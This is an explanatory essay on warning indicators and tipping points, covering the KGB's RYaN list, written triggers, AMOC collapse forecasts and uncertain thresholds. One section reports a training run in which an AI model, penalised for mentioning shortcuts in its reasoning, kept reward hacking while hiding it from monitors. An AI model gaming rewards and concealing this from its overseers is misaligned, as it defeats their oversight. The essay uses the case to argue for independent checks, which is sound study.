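The Soviet Union's RYaN programme, named from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", was one of the largest known searches for signs of a catastrophe. In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders feared that the United States might launch a surprise nuclear attack, and the KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, looked for evidence of preparations. According to CrimeReads, the KGB's London station received a list of indicators after Yuri Andropov became Soviet leader in November 1982. Oleg Gordievsky, an officer there who was spying for Britain, smuggled the document out in his pocket.

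A later version, the KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), survives in the files of the Stasi, East Germany's security service. It starts reasonably enough. Leaders planning a nuclear war would have to make the decision, consult their allies, protect themselves and send the order, and the catalogue lists signs of each step. It includes some serious military indicators, such as crews moving nuclear bombs out of storage and loading them onto aircraft that were not normally on alert.

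But it also told officers to look for:

- large numbers of official cars in the White House car park
- officials leaving receptions and dinners unexpectedly
- government employees working in the evenings and on Sundays
- campaigns to encourage blood donation
- the closure of large museums, perhaps "under the pretext of repair work"
- mass slaughter of livestock and long-term storage of the meat

Before a nuclear war, officials might work late, hospitals might seek blood and car parks might be full, but most of these things also happen when no war is coming. Officials work late on budgets, for example, and hospitals always need blood. A full car park must be about as likely either way, which means a likelihood ratio close to 1, so seeing one should hardly change anyone's estimate of the chance of war.

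The length of the list made this worse. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* counts 292 indicators in the catalogue. If each had a 5% chance (an invented figure) of appearing in a month with no attack coming, about 15 would appear in such a month on average, so an officer could always have found something to report.

Many of the signs were correlated too. A sudden crisis in the Middle East could fill the White House car park, keep officials at their desks, cancel their trips and pull them out of dinner parties. The catalogue lists these signs separately, so one cause could look like several pieces of evidence. Some indicators, such as closer surveillance of Soviet staff and the expulsion of Soviet employees, could have been reactions to the KGB's own behaviour. A host country would probably take these steps if it noticed foreign agents watching its government buildings at night.

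The most reliable sign on the KGB's list was the order to launch, but by then it would have been too late to do much. In slides for business analysts, Jablonski (2019) recommends ranking indicators by how early they can be seen as well as by how well they distinguish one outcome from another. Indicators that are visible less than a week before the event, or only once it has begun, get the lowest rank for timeliness. Much of the KGB's list consists of early signs that are weak evidence and strong evidence that appears late. The KGB may have ended up counting cars because it was looking for a surprise missile attack, which *Watchman for All Seasons* describes as leaving hardly any trace.

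Soviet officials tried to improve the system. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records talks about a new KGB system for detecting preparations for a first strike. Unredacted (2014) reports that the KGB created 300 positions for transmitting and evaluating the indicators. Summaries of the KGB's monthly reports continue until April 1989. More staff could collect more observations, but they could not make an indicator such as a blood drive stronger evidence of nuclear war.

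Some historians doubt that RYaN ever became fully operational, so it is unclear how much danger its reports created. Either way, the catalogue is flawed because it seldom specifies how many cars or late nights would be unusual and gives no instructions for responding to them.

### A penalty that hid the sign

RYaN's indicators were weak from the start. A good indicator can also become weak because somebody tries to improve the reading.

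Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and their overseers can read it for signs of trouble, such as reward hacking, which means taking a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. This gave the model an incentive to stop mentioning its shortcuts there.

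Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) compares the start of the run with the end. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone using the terms as the indicator would have concluded that the problem was going away. If hacking itself rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that the model did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46.

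Reasoning that didn't mention hacking had therefore become weaker evidence of good behaviour. Suppose a model hacks one task in five and never mentions hacking when it hasn't done any (both assumptions are invented). If its reasoning fails to mention 11.2% of its hacks, the model has still hacked in 2.7% of the cases where hacking isn't mentioned. If its reasoning fails to mention 36.4%, that share rises to 8.3%.

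This was a small run and not part of a production model, so the figures may not carry over to larger runs. There is still good reason to blame the penalty, because mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the grading process could no longer see the reasoning. Google cites the case as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Google noticed the change because it had a separate measurement taken from the solutions themselves. Anyone relying on an indicator that a person or a model could learn to suppress needs a second one that the same pressure does not affect, and should regularly check that the first still works. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, turned out to be very good at controlling what its reasoning showed. Nobody knew this when the model was released,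 because the test for that ability did not yet exist.

### What a written trigger contains

Proctor (2024), in a monograph for the US National Intelligence University, describes warning as an explicit communication that should "prompt distinct decision points". A written trigger settles in advance what the decision will be. It needs seven parts, shown here for the invented famine:

| Part | Example |
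|---|---|
| Quantity | Sunlight reaching the ground in the main grain-growing regions, compared with the 20-year average for the same month |
| Data source | Two satellite systems, with ground stations as a backup |
| Value | 10% below average for 30 days in a row |
| Who judges | A named panel of five scientists, by majority vote |
| By when | Within seven days of the thirtieth day; if the panel has not voted, the trigger counts as reached |
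| Action | Governments start rationing, divert animal feed to people and switch to hardier crops |
| Review | Every two years, but never while sunlight is more than 5% below average |

Leaving out any of these gives people something to argue about when they need to decide whether to act. Without a named data source, each side can cite whichever source suits it. Without a deadline, a panel that dislikes the decision can keep asking for more data, which has the same effect as refusing to act. The judges should also be people who would neither pay for the action nor be blamed for a false alarm.

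The action has to be specific too. If the commitment were only that "governments will consider further measures", governments could do nothing and still claim to have kept it. In this example, the trigger starts a response but doesn't end other prevention work. If the cause were a nuclear war, diplomats would still have good reason to try to prevent a second one.

Writing all this down beforehand makes it harder to change the threshold later. Once sunlight has fallen by 10% and rationing is a real expense, farmers, ministers and voters will all have reasons to wish that the threshold had been 15%, and some of their arguments may sound convincing. People who choose the threshold in a normal year don't yet know which answer will be convenient. Cremer and Whittlestone complain that surveys of when AI milestones will arrive don't show what would change the experts' minds. Asking each expert to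 propose a trigger would show this before anyone had a particular result to defend.

Choosing signs afterwards can also make people overestimate the risk. Suppose there are 20 independent signs that people might find worrying, each as strong as the one in the earlier example, and nobody has said in advance which of them counts. Even if no catastrophe is coming, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear. Someone who picks out that sign afterwards may think it has raised the probability of catastrophe from 1% to 14%, but learning only that at least one of the 20 has appeared should raise it to about 1.6%. The 14% figure would have been right if people had named that one sign beforehand and ignored the other 19.

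A written trigger can still be wrong. Cremer and Whittlestone expect experts to revise their maps as research reveals new connections, which can turn a minor milestone into an important one. Instruments also improve, and models learn to hide things. The example therefore includes a review every two years. The ban on changing the rule while sunlight is well below average has a drawback, since scientists might discover a mistake during those months. They could publish the correction immediately for the panel to consider at the next review, but the old value would stand until then.

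## Measuring how close a system is to a tipping point

The famine trigger is fairly easy to set because weaker sunlight harms crops directly. A trigger for a tipping point is harder to set because people may not know how much warming or meltwater would cross it. But some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, and people can measure this slowing without knowing where the threshold is. The method needs a long record of fluctuations in a system that keeps returning to a resting state, so it suits ocean currents, ice sheets and forests better than wars or new technologies.

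### A ball in a valley

A system with a tipping point is like a ball at the bottom of a valley. The ball's position represents the state of the system, and small random pushes, such as the effect of weather on an ocean current, keep knocking it up the sides. In a steep valley, the ball soon rolls back. If the valley slowly becomes shallower, the ball wanders further from the bottom and takes longer to return. Researchers call this slower return "critical slowing down". When the valley flattens completely, the ball rolls away into another one.

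Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, review the mathematics. Close to the resting state, the standard equation is:

dy = −αy dt + σ dW

Here y is the distance from the resting state, α is the rate at which the system returns to it, and σ dW stands for random pushes of strength σ. Researchers can rarely watch one push and one clean recovery, so they estimate α from the fluctuations. Two statistics depend on it:

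lag-one autocorrelation = e^(−αΔ)

variance = σ² / (2α)

The lag-one autocorrelation measures how closely each reading resembles the one before it, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Δ is the time between readings. The variance measures how widely the readings spread. The table uses invented values of α and yearly readings:

| α (per year) | Time to recover halfway | Autocorrelation | Variance |
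|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 years | 0.37 | 0.5σ² |
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 0.61 | σ² |
| 0.1 | 6.9 years | 0.90 | 5σ² |

When α falls from 1 to 0.1, the variance grows tenfold. But it would also grow tenfold if α stayed the same and the pushes became about three times as strong. The autocorrelation in this equation does not depend on σ, so it helps tell the two explanations apart.

Both statistics are hard to estimate from a short record, and harder when the system slows down, because each reading then closely resembles the last and another year of data adds little information. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) gives the typical error in the variance estimate as √(2/(αT)) times the true variance, where T is the length of the record. With 50 years of data, the error is 20% when α is 1 and 63% when α is 0.1.

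### From slowing down to a date

A falling α means the system is becoming less stable. To estimate when it will tip, researchers have to extrapolate the trend, and the right way to do so depends on the kind of tipping point.

A bifurcation is a point where a resting state disappears or loses its stability. In the most commonly assumed kind, the fold, the bottom of the valley meets the top of the neighbouring ridge and both vanish. If the forcing (the outside pressure on the system) changes steadily, α² falls linearly as a fold approaches. Before a Hopf bifurcation, where the system starts to swing back and forth, α itself falls linearly.

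Suppose α has fallen from 1 to 0.8 over 40 years. If a fold is coming, α² falls linearly, so its drop from 1 to 0.64 means it will reach zero in another 71 years. If a Hopf bifurcation is coming, α itself falls linearly and will reach zero in another 160 years. The same measurements give very different dates, and both calculations assume that the system is going to tip.

### Four assumptions

Du Plessis and colleagues list four assumptions behind this kind of warning, which researchers do not always state:

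| Assumption | What can go wrong if it fails |
|---|---|
| Slow forcing takes the system through a bifurcation where its resting state loses stability | The system tips without slowing down first, or a slow natural cycle looks like a loss of stability |
| The noise is simple and weak | Changes in the noise imitate slowing down, or a large push tips the system early |
| There are enough good data, taken often enough | Researchers miss real slowing, or mistake a change of instruments for slowing |
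| The system is close to the bifurcation, and the forcing keeps changing slowly in the same direction | The predicted date is wrong, or a smaller tipping event comes first and nobody foresees it |

The fourth assumption is a problem for early warning because the simple formulas for a fold hold only near the fold, while a warning is most useful when the system is still far from it.

It is often unclear how to check these assumptions for a real system. Du Plessis and colleagues add that there is no accepted way to estimate the probability that they are true. A forecast's error bars usually cover only the uncertainty that remains if the assumptions are true.

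Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tested what happens when some of the assumptions behind dating methods are false. They simulated a system whose stability never changed, so it could never tip, but let its average drift and made successive random pushes more and more alike. They then applied three dating methods to 10,000 simulated records. A method that extends the trend in autocorrelation predicted a tipping date in about three-quarters of the records. A maximum likelihood method, which looks for the model settings that make the observed data most probable, predicted one every time. Even a method designed to allow for this kind of noise gave a date about half the time, because random errors in a flat trend point towards tipping as often as away from it. The method extends whatever slope it finds,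 although a significance test would have dismissed most of those trends.

### Slow forcing, noise and fast forcing

Critical slowing down gives warning when slow forcing flattens the valley. A system can also tip in two other ways.

Noise can push a system out of its current state without any change in the system's underlying stability. There is then no classical warning, because nothing causes α to change. Du Plessis and colleagues give the example of a glacial lake that drains after extreme rainfall. Forecasters can at best estimate the chance of such an event within a given period.

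When external conditions change quickly, a system's stable state can shift faster than the system can follow. The system may then tip into a different state even though the original stable state never disappeared. Classical indicators give no warning of this, or give it too late. However, a system can pass a tipping point safely if conditions are reversed quickly enough to keep the overshoot brief.

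Slow forcing and noise often act together, because as forcing makes a system less stable, a smaller random push can tip it. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen calculated how this limits the warning for the Atlantic circulation. With a 50-year record, they could expect to detect rising variance only once the system was fairly close to its tipping point. As it got closer still, the average wait for noise to tip it would fall below 50 years, so it could tip before they detected anything useful in the record. In their fitted model, the useful period for detecting a warning runs from about 60 years to about 20 years before the tipping point. A warning in the last ten years of that period would come less than 30 years before the tipping point, and reaching net zero may take 30 years.

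### The Atlantic circulation

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) carries warm surface water north and returns cold water south at depth. Its collapse would severely disrupt the climate, especially in north-western Europe, but would probably not be an existential catastrophe in itself. It is a useful case because researchers have tried to estimate the date of its tipping point, and others have checked their work in detail.

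Instruments have measured the circulation continuously only since 2004, so Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used an indirect record, the sea surface temperatures from 1870 to 2020 in the subpolar gyre, a system of rotating currents in the North Atlantic. They subtracted twice the global average change in sea surface temperature to remove the effect of general warming. The record's variance and autocorrelation had both risen above their earlier range by about 1970. They fitted a fold model in which the circulation was stable until 1924 and has since moved steadily towards tipping. One method gave a tipping date of 2057 and another gave 2065, with a 95% confidence interval of 2037 to 2109.

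That interval had already changed twice. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen gave 2034 to 2128 in a preprint, and the published paper first gave 2025 to 2095. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2024), in *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023*, then reported two coding errors, one of which had shifted the estimate by eight years. Critics found much larger changes when they altered the method and the data.

Morr, Boers and colleagues (2026), in *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time of a potential AMOC collapse*, focused on the statistics. The original method included a penalty that discouraged small values of one parameter, which controls how quickly the system responds. When they removed it, the upper end of the interval jumped by centuries or millennia. The table compares the results:

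| Analysis | Range of tipping dates |
|---|---|
| Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, corrected | 2037–2109 |
| The same, subtracting global warming once instead of twice | 2075–2288 |
| Morr and colleagues, with a weaker assumption in place of the penalty | 2055–2512 |
| Morr and colleagues, no penalty, original code | 2042–2834 |
| Morr and colleagues, no penalty, improved code | 2042–5108 |
| Ben-Yami and colleagues, allowing for uncertainty in the data | 2050–never |

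A method's 95% intervals should contain the true value at least 95% of the time. Morr and colleagues tested this on simulated records with known tipping dates. In one extreme case, where the true date was 3924, the original code's intervals never contained it, and an improved version's did only 45% of the time. The method did much better when they used the values that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen had estimated, but nobody knows whether those values are right for the real ocean.

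The 95% in a confidence interval describes how often the method would produce an interval containing the true tipping date over many repeated records, so even a sound interval would not mean that there was a 95% chance of tipping between 2037 and 2109. To find the probability of tipping in a particular period, researchers would also need to say how likely each date seemed before they saw the data, and how likely the circulation was never to tip.

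Morr and colleagues raise a more basic problem: the fold model always contains a tipping point. They tried a slightly more flexible model that allows either a tipping point or a smooth, reversible decline. It fitted the record at least as well, and its best fit showed the circulation weakening without tipping. They then used this model to generate 1,000 artificial records and applied the original method to them. The method still tended to predict tipping around the middle of this century. If it gives much the same date whether or not tipping is coming, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the date is very weak evidence that the circulation will tip.

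The temperature records are another source of error. Few ships took measurements in the nineteenth century, so compilers have to fill large gaps. In the dataset that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used, filling the gaps smooths out some of the early variability, so part of the later rise in variance is artificial. When Ben-Yami and colleagues applied the same method and fingerprint to other datasets, some of the estimated tipping dates fell in the 3000s. With other fingerprints, the dates ran beyond 4700.

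Ben-Yami and colleagues still think that detecting a loss of stability is much sounder than dating a collapse. They cite earlier work in which α had fallen significantly across several Atlantic fingerprints, even after allowing for uncertainty in the data. Morr and colleagues found that the fingerprint used for the 2023 estimate no longer passed its initial test once they weighted the areas correctly and removed cells covered by sea ice. They do not dispute that the circulation may have become less stable or that it might collapse.

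Slowing down in subpolar gyre temperatures could also be a real warning of a different event. The gyre may have its own tipping point, at which deep mixing stops and the region cools abruptly. *Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic atmospheric and oceanic circulations and their predictability* (2025) cites estimates of 36.4% and 45.5% for the likelihood of such cooling, from two generations of climate models.

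Physics-based indicators avoid some of these problems because they track a particular mechanism. The Atlantic circulation carries salt north, which makes the water there denser and helps it sink. If the circulation weakens, less salt arrives, which can weaken it further. Researchers can look for this feedback by measuring how much fresh water the circulation carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic. *New Physics-Based Early Warning Signal shows AMOC is on Tipping Course* (2023) concludes that the circulation is heading towards tipping.

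Physics-based indicators still need decades of measurements, as *Key drivers* points out. It cites an estimate that the instruments in place since 2004 would need at least 29 to 67 years of data to detect a decline with 90% confidence, which means waiting until between 2033 and 2071. Signs of slowing down could take much longer to detect. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, found up to 250 years of warning in a climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring.

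The newest results disagree about the circulation's current state as well as its future. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) supports the view that the danger of tipping is growing. *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) finds no sign that the circulation has weakened so far. In the fold model, the circulation should weaken as it loses stability, so the second result is evidence against that model. It would not rule out tipping caused by noise or fast forcing.

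Climate model results are somewhat reassuring about this century. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility of future Atlantic overturning changes* (2026) reports that models consistently project a weaker Atlantic overturning circulation by 2100. The UN climate panel's latest full assessment found that none of the newest models showed an abrupt collapse by then, although the panel had less confidence in this finding than before. *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt* (2026) concludes that the circulation could recover even while the Greenland ice sheet kept melting.

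A model run that shows no collapse by 2100 can still be on its way to one. Drijfhout and Rahmstorf (2025) study runs heading for a shutdown of the northern part of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC). Researchers have long worried that models make the AMOC too stable. *Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?* (2026) raises the possibility that models also let a collapsed AMOC restart too easily, which would make their simulated recoveries too optimistic.

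The evidence for a loss of stability is suggestive but disputed, and there is no good evidence for any particular date of collapse. The predicted year would therefore be a bad trigger for committing to mitigation, because a change of dataset could move it by a millennium.

### Scoring a warning

The Atlantic forecasts are also hard to check. Nobody can prove that "the circulation will tip one day" is false, because tipping might always come later. Du Plessis and colleagues argue that a forecast needs a time horizon, such as "within the next 50 years", before anyone can measure its skill. A shorter horizon also makes it safer to extrapolate from a trend.

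A forecast also has to define the event it predicts. According to *Predicting tipping points* (2026), it can be hard to decide in practice how large a change counts as tipping. The Atlantic overturning circulation, for example, could collapse only in part, a possibility discussed in *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse*. Du Plessis and colleagues cite an estimate, from a simple model, of a 15% chance of partial collapse over the next 100 years. If the definition doesn't cover partial collapse, people who predicted a collapse and people who predicted none could both claim to have been right after one.

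With a horizon and a definition, researchers can count successes and failures. Suppose they simulate 200 oceans and give a warning whenever an indicator passes a fixed value (these results are invented):

| | Tips within 50 years | Does not tip within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 40 | 30 |
| No warning | 10 | 120 |

There are 10 misses and 30 false alarms. The sensitivity, or share of tipping cases that got a warning, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. The specificity, or share of other cases that got no warning, is 120 out of 150, also 80%. The informedness is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0.6 here. A perfect indicator scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.

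Informedness is more useful than the share of correct forecasts. Someone who never gave a warning would be right about 150 of the 200 oceans, or 75%, but would miss every collapse and have an informedness of 0.

Lowering the warning threshold produces fewer misses but more false alarms. Researchers plot this trade-off as a curve and measure the area under it. The area is the chance that the indicator is higher in a randomly chosen ocean that tips than in a randomly chosen one that does not. An area of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

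These scores come almost entirely from simulations, because very few large climate systems have tipped while anyone was measuring them. The simulations have to include systems that never tip, because testing an indicator only on past collapses shows how often it appeared before a collapse but not how often it appears when nothing happens. Du Plessis and colleagues report that machine learning methods can detect more tipping events with fewer false alarms than classical methods, but they remain prone to false alarms in cases unlike their training data.

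A warning of a rare event can be more likely wrong than right, even when the indicator has a good score. The indicator in the table has a likelihood ratio of 80 / 20, or 4, so a warning would raise a 5% chance of tipping to only about 17%.

The count also ignores whether a warning arrives early enough to use. Researchers could correct for this by counting late warnings as misses.

### A warning for fast forcing

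Ritchie, Kachhara and Ashwin (2026), in *Evaluating the skill of a geometric early warning for tipping*, used this kind of scoring to test a warning for fast forcing, where classical indicators fail. Their model describes the state of the Atlantic circulation with only two numbers, the saltiness of the northern Atlantic and of the tropical Atlantic. Fresh water flows into the ocean at a rate that rises for 100 years, stays at its peak for some time and then falls for 200 years. The peak is never high enough to cause tipping if the flow changes slowly.

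Without noise, the circulation survives a 300-year peak in the flow of fresh water but collapses after a 400-year peak. The two cases are identical for the first 400 years, so an observer in year 399 who knew the modelled ocean's complete state and history still could not tell whether the circulation would collapse. That depends on whether the flow of fresh water starts to fall the following year or a century later.

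The geometric warning therefore takes future forcing into account. On a map of all possible combinations of northern and tropical saltiness, a boundary separates the states that will end in collapse under a given plan of future forcing from those that will not. Ritchie and colleagues find this boundary by starting at the end of the forcing, when the ridge between the two valleys is fixed, and running the model backwards. The indicator is the distance from the current state to the boundary, positive on the safe side and negative on the other. Its sign shows whether the system is already on course to collapse under that plan, not whether its resting state is losing stability.

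They then added noise and compared 100 runs that collapsed with 100 that did not, all with the same 300-year peak. After 100 years, no indicator did better than chance. The geometric indicator was somewhat better than chance by year 300, and by year 400, when the flow of fresh water began to fall, it separated the two groups almost perfectly. The classical return rate, α, stayed near chance throughout the forcing and was worse than chance by the end. When Ritchie and colleagues set it to catch at least 95% of collapses, it usually gave false alarms in more than 80% of the runs that did not collapse.

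Northern saltiness alone did almost as well as the geometric indicator, but only if the researchers kept adjusting the warning level to the best value for each moment, which they could do because they already knew which runs would collapse. With one fixed level, saltiness did much worse, while the geometric indicator worked well with a level fixed at zero. This is an advantage for a written trigger, because people have to choose its value beforehand.

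The method is still far from usable in the real ocean. Finding the boundary is manageable with two variables but very difficult in a full climate model, which has a huge number. The method also requires a good model of the system and an accurate measurement of its current state. Because future forcing is uncertain, Ritchie and colleagues say the method should give probabilities, but nobody has yet developed such a version. For the Atlantic, future forcing depends largely on emissions, so anyone using the indicator would have to assume how far people will cut them, perhaps in response to the warning.

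## Why an unknown tipping point blurs the line between prevention and response

Even if people could measure a system's present state perfectly, they might not know whether to keep trying to prevent a catastrophe or commit to a response. They would also need to know where the tipping point is, and whether there is a single point at all. A tipping point can be "fuzzy" for six reasons, and more research helps with only some of them.

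### Six sources of fuzziness

*‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (Kopp, Gilmore et al., 2025) cites a review which estimates that the threshold for a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation lies between 1.4 °C and 8.0 °C of warming. If an exact threshold exists, scientists could in principle narrow that range.

An exact threshold may not exist. Kopp and colleagues point out that in at least some climate models, the ocean circulation collapses in some runs and survives in others under identical greenhouse gas levels. If the real ocean behaves like this, researchers can at best estimate the odds of collapse at each level of warming.

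Summer sea ice in the Arctic shrinks in proportion to the forcing, so each bit of extra warming removes a bit more ice, without a single tipping point. People can still pick a threshold for action, but it would be their choice rather than a physical boundary.

A system can cross its threshold long before anyone sees the effects. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Governing the unthinkable* reports that warm-water coral reefs have reached their tipping point and will probably die back over the next two decades. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) compares the problem to skating on thin ice. After the first crack, the skater can still turn back while the ice holds, and the harm depends on how far away the shore is. In the paper's model, however, the planner learns that the system has crossed the threshold only when the catastrophe occurs.

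**Reversible overshoot.** As Sinet and colleagues noted, a system can return safely from a brief overshoot, so prevention may still be possible after a threshold is crossed. Ritchie (2025), in *Climate tipping is not instantaneous*, suggests that the world could avoid all the climate tipping events studied if warming stayed above 1.5 °C for no more than 30 years and peaked below 2.5 °C. Coral reefs look like an exception because, according to the climate research centre CICERO, they respond so quickly that even a short overshoot is likely to tip them.

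**Vagueness about the loss.** People who agreed on every fact about the system could still disagree about when its decline became an existential catastrophe.

### An unknown threshold with a delay

Suppose a system has an unknown threshold between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. The pressure on the system starts at 0 and rises by 1 a year, and the effects of crossing the threshold appear exactly 20 years later. In year 50, nobody has seen any effects.

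If the threshold were 30 or lower, the pressure would have crossed it by year 30 and the effects would be visible by now, so the threshold must be between 30 and 100. There is a 20/70 chance, or about 29%, that it is between 30 and 50, in which case the pressure has already crossed it and the effects are still to come. With no delay, this chance would be zero, because people would have seen the effects of any crossing immediately.

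Liski and Salanié call this probability the "legacy of the past" and give a general formula for it:

m = 1 − (1 − F) / p

Here m is the chance that the pressure has already crossed the threshold. F and p are both judged at the start. F is the chance that the threshold is below the highest pressure reached so far, and p is the chance of seeing no effects by now. In the example, F is 0.5 and p is 0.7, so m is again 29%.

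Economists had mostly avoided such intermediate values. Liski and Salanié describe one group of models in which the catastrophe is certainly on its way and another in which people have certainly avoided it so far. Crépin and Nævdal (2019) make a similar criticism in *Inertia Risk*, arguing that once a model includes delays, the probability that a catastrophe will eventually happen can be anything from 0 to 1.

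A year without visible effects is not reassuring if the pressure is still rising. It rules out one more low value for the threshold, but the pressure also passes another possible value that year. Even with no visible effects, the chance that the pressure has crossed the threshold rises to 40% in year 70, 50% in year 80 and 100% by year 100.

If people instead hold the pressure at 50 from year 50 onwards, the chance falls to 17% after ten years and to zero after twenty. It reaches zero because the delay is assumed to be exactly 20 years. If the delay varied at random, as Liski and Salanié assume, and averaged 20 years, the chance would be 27% in year 50 and still 12% after twenty years at constant pressure.

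The route to the present level matters too. The table shows three ways of reaching a pressure of 50 in year 50, with the fixed delay:

| History | Thresholds ruled out | Chance of having crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Early rise: up by 2 a year for 25 years, then level | Up to 50 | 0% |
| Steady rise: up by 1 a year for 50 years | Up to 30 | 29% |
| Recent rise: level at 0 for 30 years, then up by 2.5 a year | None | 50% |

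Guillouet and Martimort (2026) reach the same conclusion with a different model in *Acting in the Darkness*. Survival is good news after a long period of stable pressure, but it provides almost no evidence after a sudden increase. A trigger based only on the current level of pressure would treat all three histories alike.

The 29% also depends on the starting assumption that every threshold is equally likely. If we instead assumed that each value above 50 was three times as likely as each value below it, the chance after the same 50 quiet years would be about 12%. For a real system, experts may disagree about the starting probabilities by much more than this, and observations cannot resolve their disagreement until effects appear.

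### Dividing effort between prevention and response

A 29% chance of having crossed the threshold leaves a 71% chance that prevention can still work. Suppose the pressure will rise by another 20 and then stop, unless a prevention programme holds it at 50. Suppose also that every crossing leads to a global catastrophe unless people have prepared a response, which halves the chance. The table gives the probability of a global catastrophe for each history:

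| History | Neither programme | Prevention only | Response only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early rise | 40% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Steady rise | 57% | 29% | 29% | 14% |
| Recent rise | 70% | 50% | 35% | 25% |

After an early rise, prevention removes the whole risk and a response adds nothing. After a recent rise, response is the better choice if people can afford only one programme, though prevention still helps. After a steady rise, the two are equally useful, and adding the second halves the remaining risk. The best division of effort therefore shifts gradually as the probability changes, and there may be no moment when people should switch entirely from one programme to the other.

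Prevention and response can still compete. After a steady rise, response lowers the risk by 29 percentage points on its own but by only 14 if prevention is already in place. A government with a limited budget might reasonably decide the second programme is not worth its cost. Competition for attention can do more harm. Milkoreit and Willcock (2025), in *Governance of Earth system tipping points*, warn of a "derailment risk", in which governments spend so much on disasters and adaptation that they neglect to cut emissions, which would lead to more disasters.

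Milkoreit and Willcock's own framework has three phases. Before tipping, governments concentrate on prevention but also prepare for the impacts. While the system reorganises, they deal with the damage, and once it has settled into its new state, they adjust to that. Prevention makes sense only in the first phase. This order is sensible, but in year 50 of the example nobody could tell which phase the system was in. Different systems can also be in different phases at the same time. Milkoreit and Willcock suggest that by 2030 coral reefs might be reorganising while the Amazon and the Atlantic circulation had yet to tip. Because one tipping event can help cause another, governments responding to the first would still have reason to try to prevent the rest.

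Prevention and response help each other when the same action serves both. Lowering the pressure makes a crossing less likely, and it may also reduce the damage if the crossing has already happened, as when the skater turns back towards the shore. Liski and Salanié combine the two effects. Leaving out an adjustment for the delay, the expected harm from one more unit of pressure is:

(1 − m) × h × D + m × D′

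The first part covers the case where the threshold is still ahead. Here, h is the chance that the next unit crosses it, and D is the damage if it does. The second part covers the case where the pressure has already crossed the threshold, and D′ is the extra damage that one more unit then causes.

In year 50 of the example, h is 1/50, or 2%. Let D be 1,000. If people were sure they had not crossed the threshold, one more unit would cost 20. The table shows how the cost changes with m, for a low and a high value of D′:

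| Chance of having crossed (m) | Cost if D′ is 5 | Cost if D′ is 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 20 |
| 29% | 16 | 31 |
| 100% | 5 | 60 |

If restraint does little good once the tipping point has been crossed, a higher probability of having already crossed it weakens the case for restraint. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism. But that higher probability is a reason for more caution if late restraint still does a lot of good. People who disagree about what to do when the probability rises may therefore agree about the probability itself and disagree about whether late action works.

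Liski and Salanié apply this to an epidemic that might overwhelm the health system. If the planner values lives highly relative to economic activity and cases have risen quickly, the best policy in their model is a strict early lockdown. As time passes without a collapse, the danger left over from the earlier rise shrinks, and the planner can let infections increase again. Two countries with the same priorities and number of cases could therefore be right to choose opposite policies if their cases rose at different speeds.

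Guillouet and Martimort find that, in their model, once the planner is almost sure of having passed the tipping point, the best policy is close to ignoring the future altogether. However, they assume that nothing people do after that point can affect the chance of catastrophe. Applying this result to an existential risk would require strong evidence for that assumption, because the harm from being wrong would be so large.

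### Disagreement about what counts as the loss

The calculations so far assume that people know what they are trying to avoid, but Greaves shows that this is less clear than it seems. One definition in that survey counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. Greaves accepts that "a large fraction" is vague, and says that 90% and 50% would both be reasonable figures.

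Suppose a world dictatorship slowly tightens its control, and a future under permanent dictatorship would be worth nothing. Suppose also that the chance of ever overthrowing it falls from 100% to 50% after ten years and to 10% after thirty. Humanity has then suffered an existential catastrophe by year 10 on the 50% standard, but only in year 30 on the 90% standard. Two governments that agree on all these figures could still date the catastrophe twenty years apart because they use different standards.

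Greaves also considers defining an existential catastrophe by how things actually turn out. Under this definition, if people have a 1% chance of overthrowing a dictatorship, its takeover was probably an existential catastrophe, but nobody can be certain until the future has run its course. A trigger for mitigation has to be usable before then, so a definition based on expected value is more useful for planning. It lets people call the takeover a catastrophe when it happens, even though they might still overthrow the dictatorship.

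In another of Greaves's cases, which combines vagueness with delay, a dictatorship uses advanced AI to make its rule permanent. Only its inner circle knows this, and everyone else keeps hoping to overthrow it. Greaves thinks the catastrophe happens at the takeover, and that a later discovery of the truth would only be evidence of it. That discovery would also come too late for prevention.

### Accumulative risk from AI

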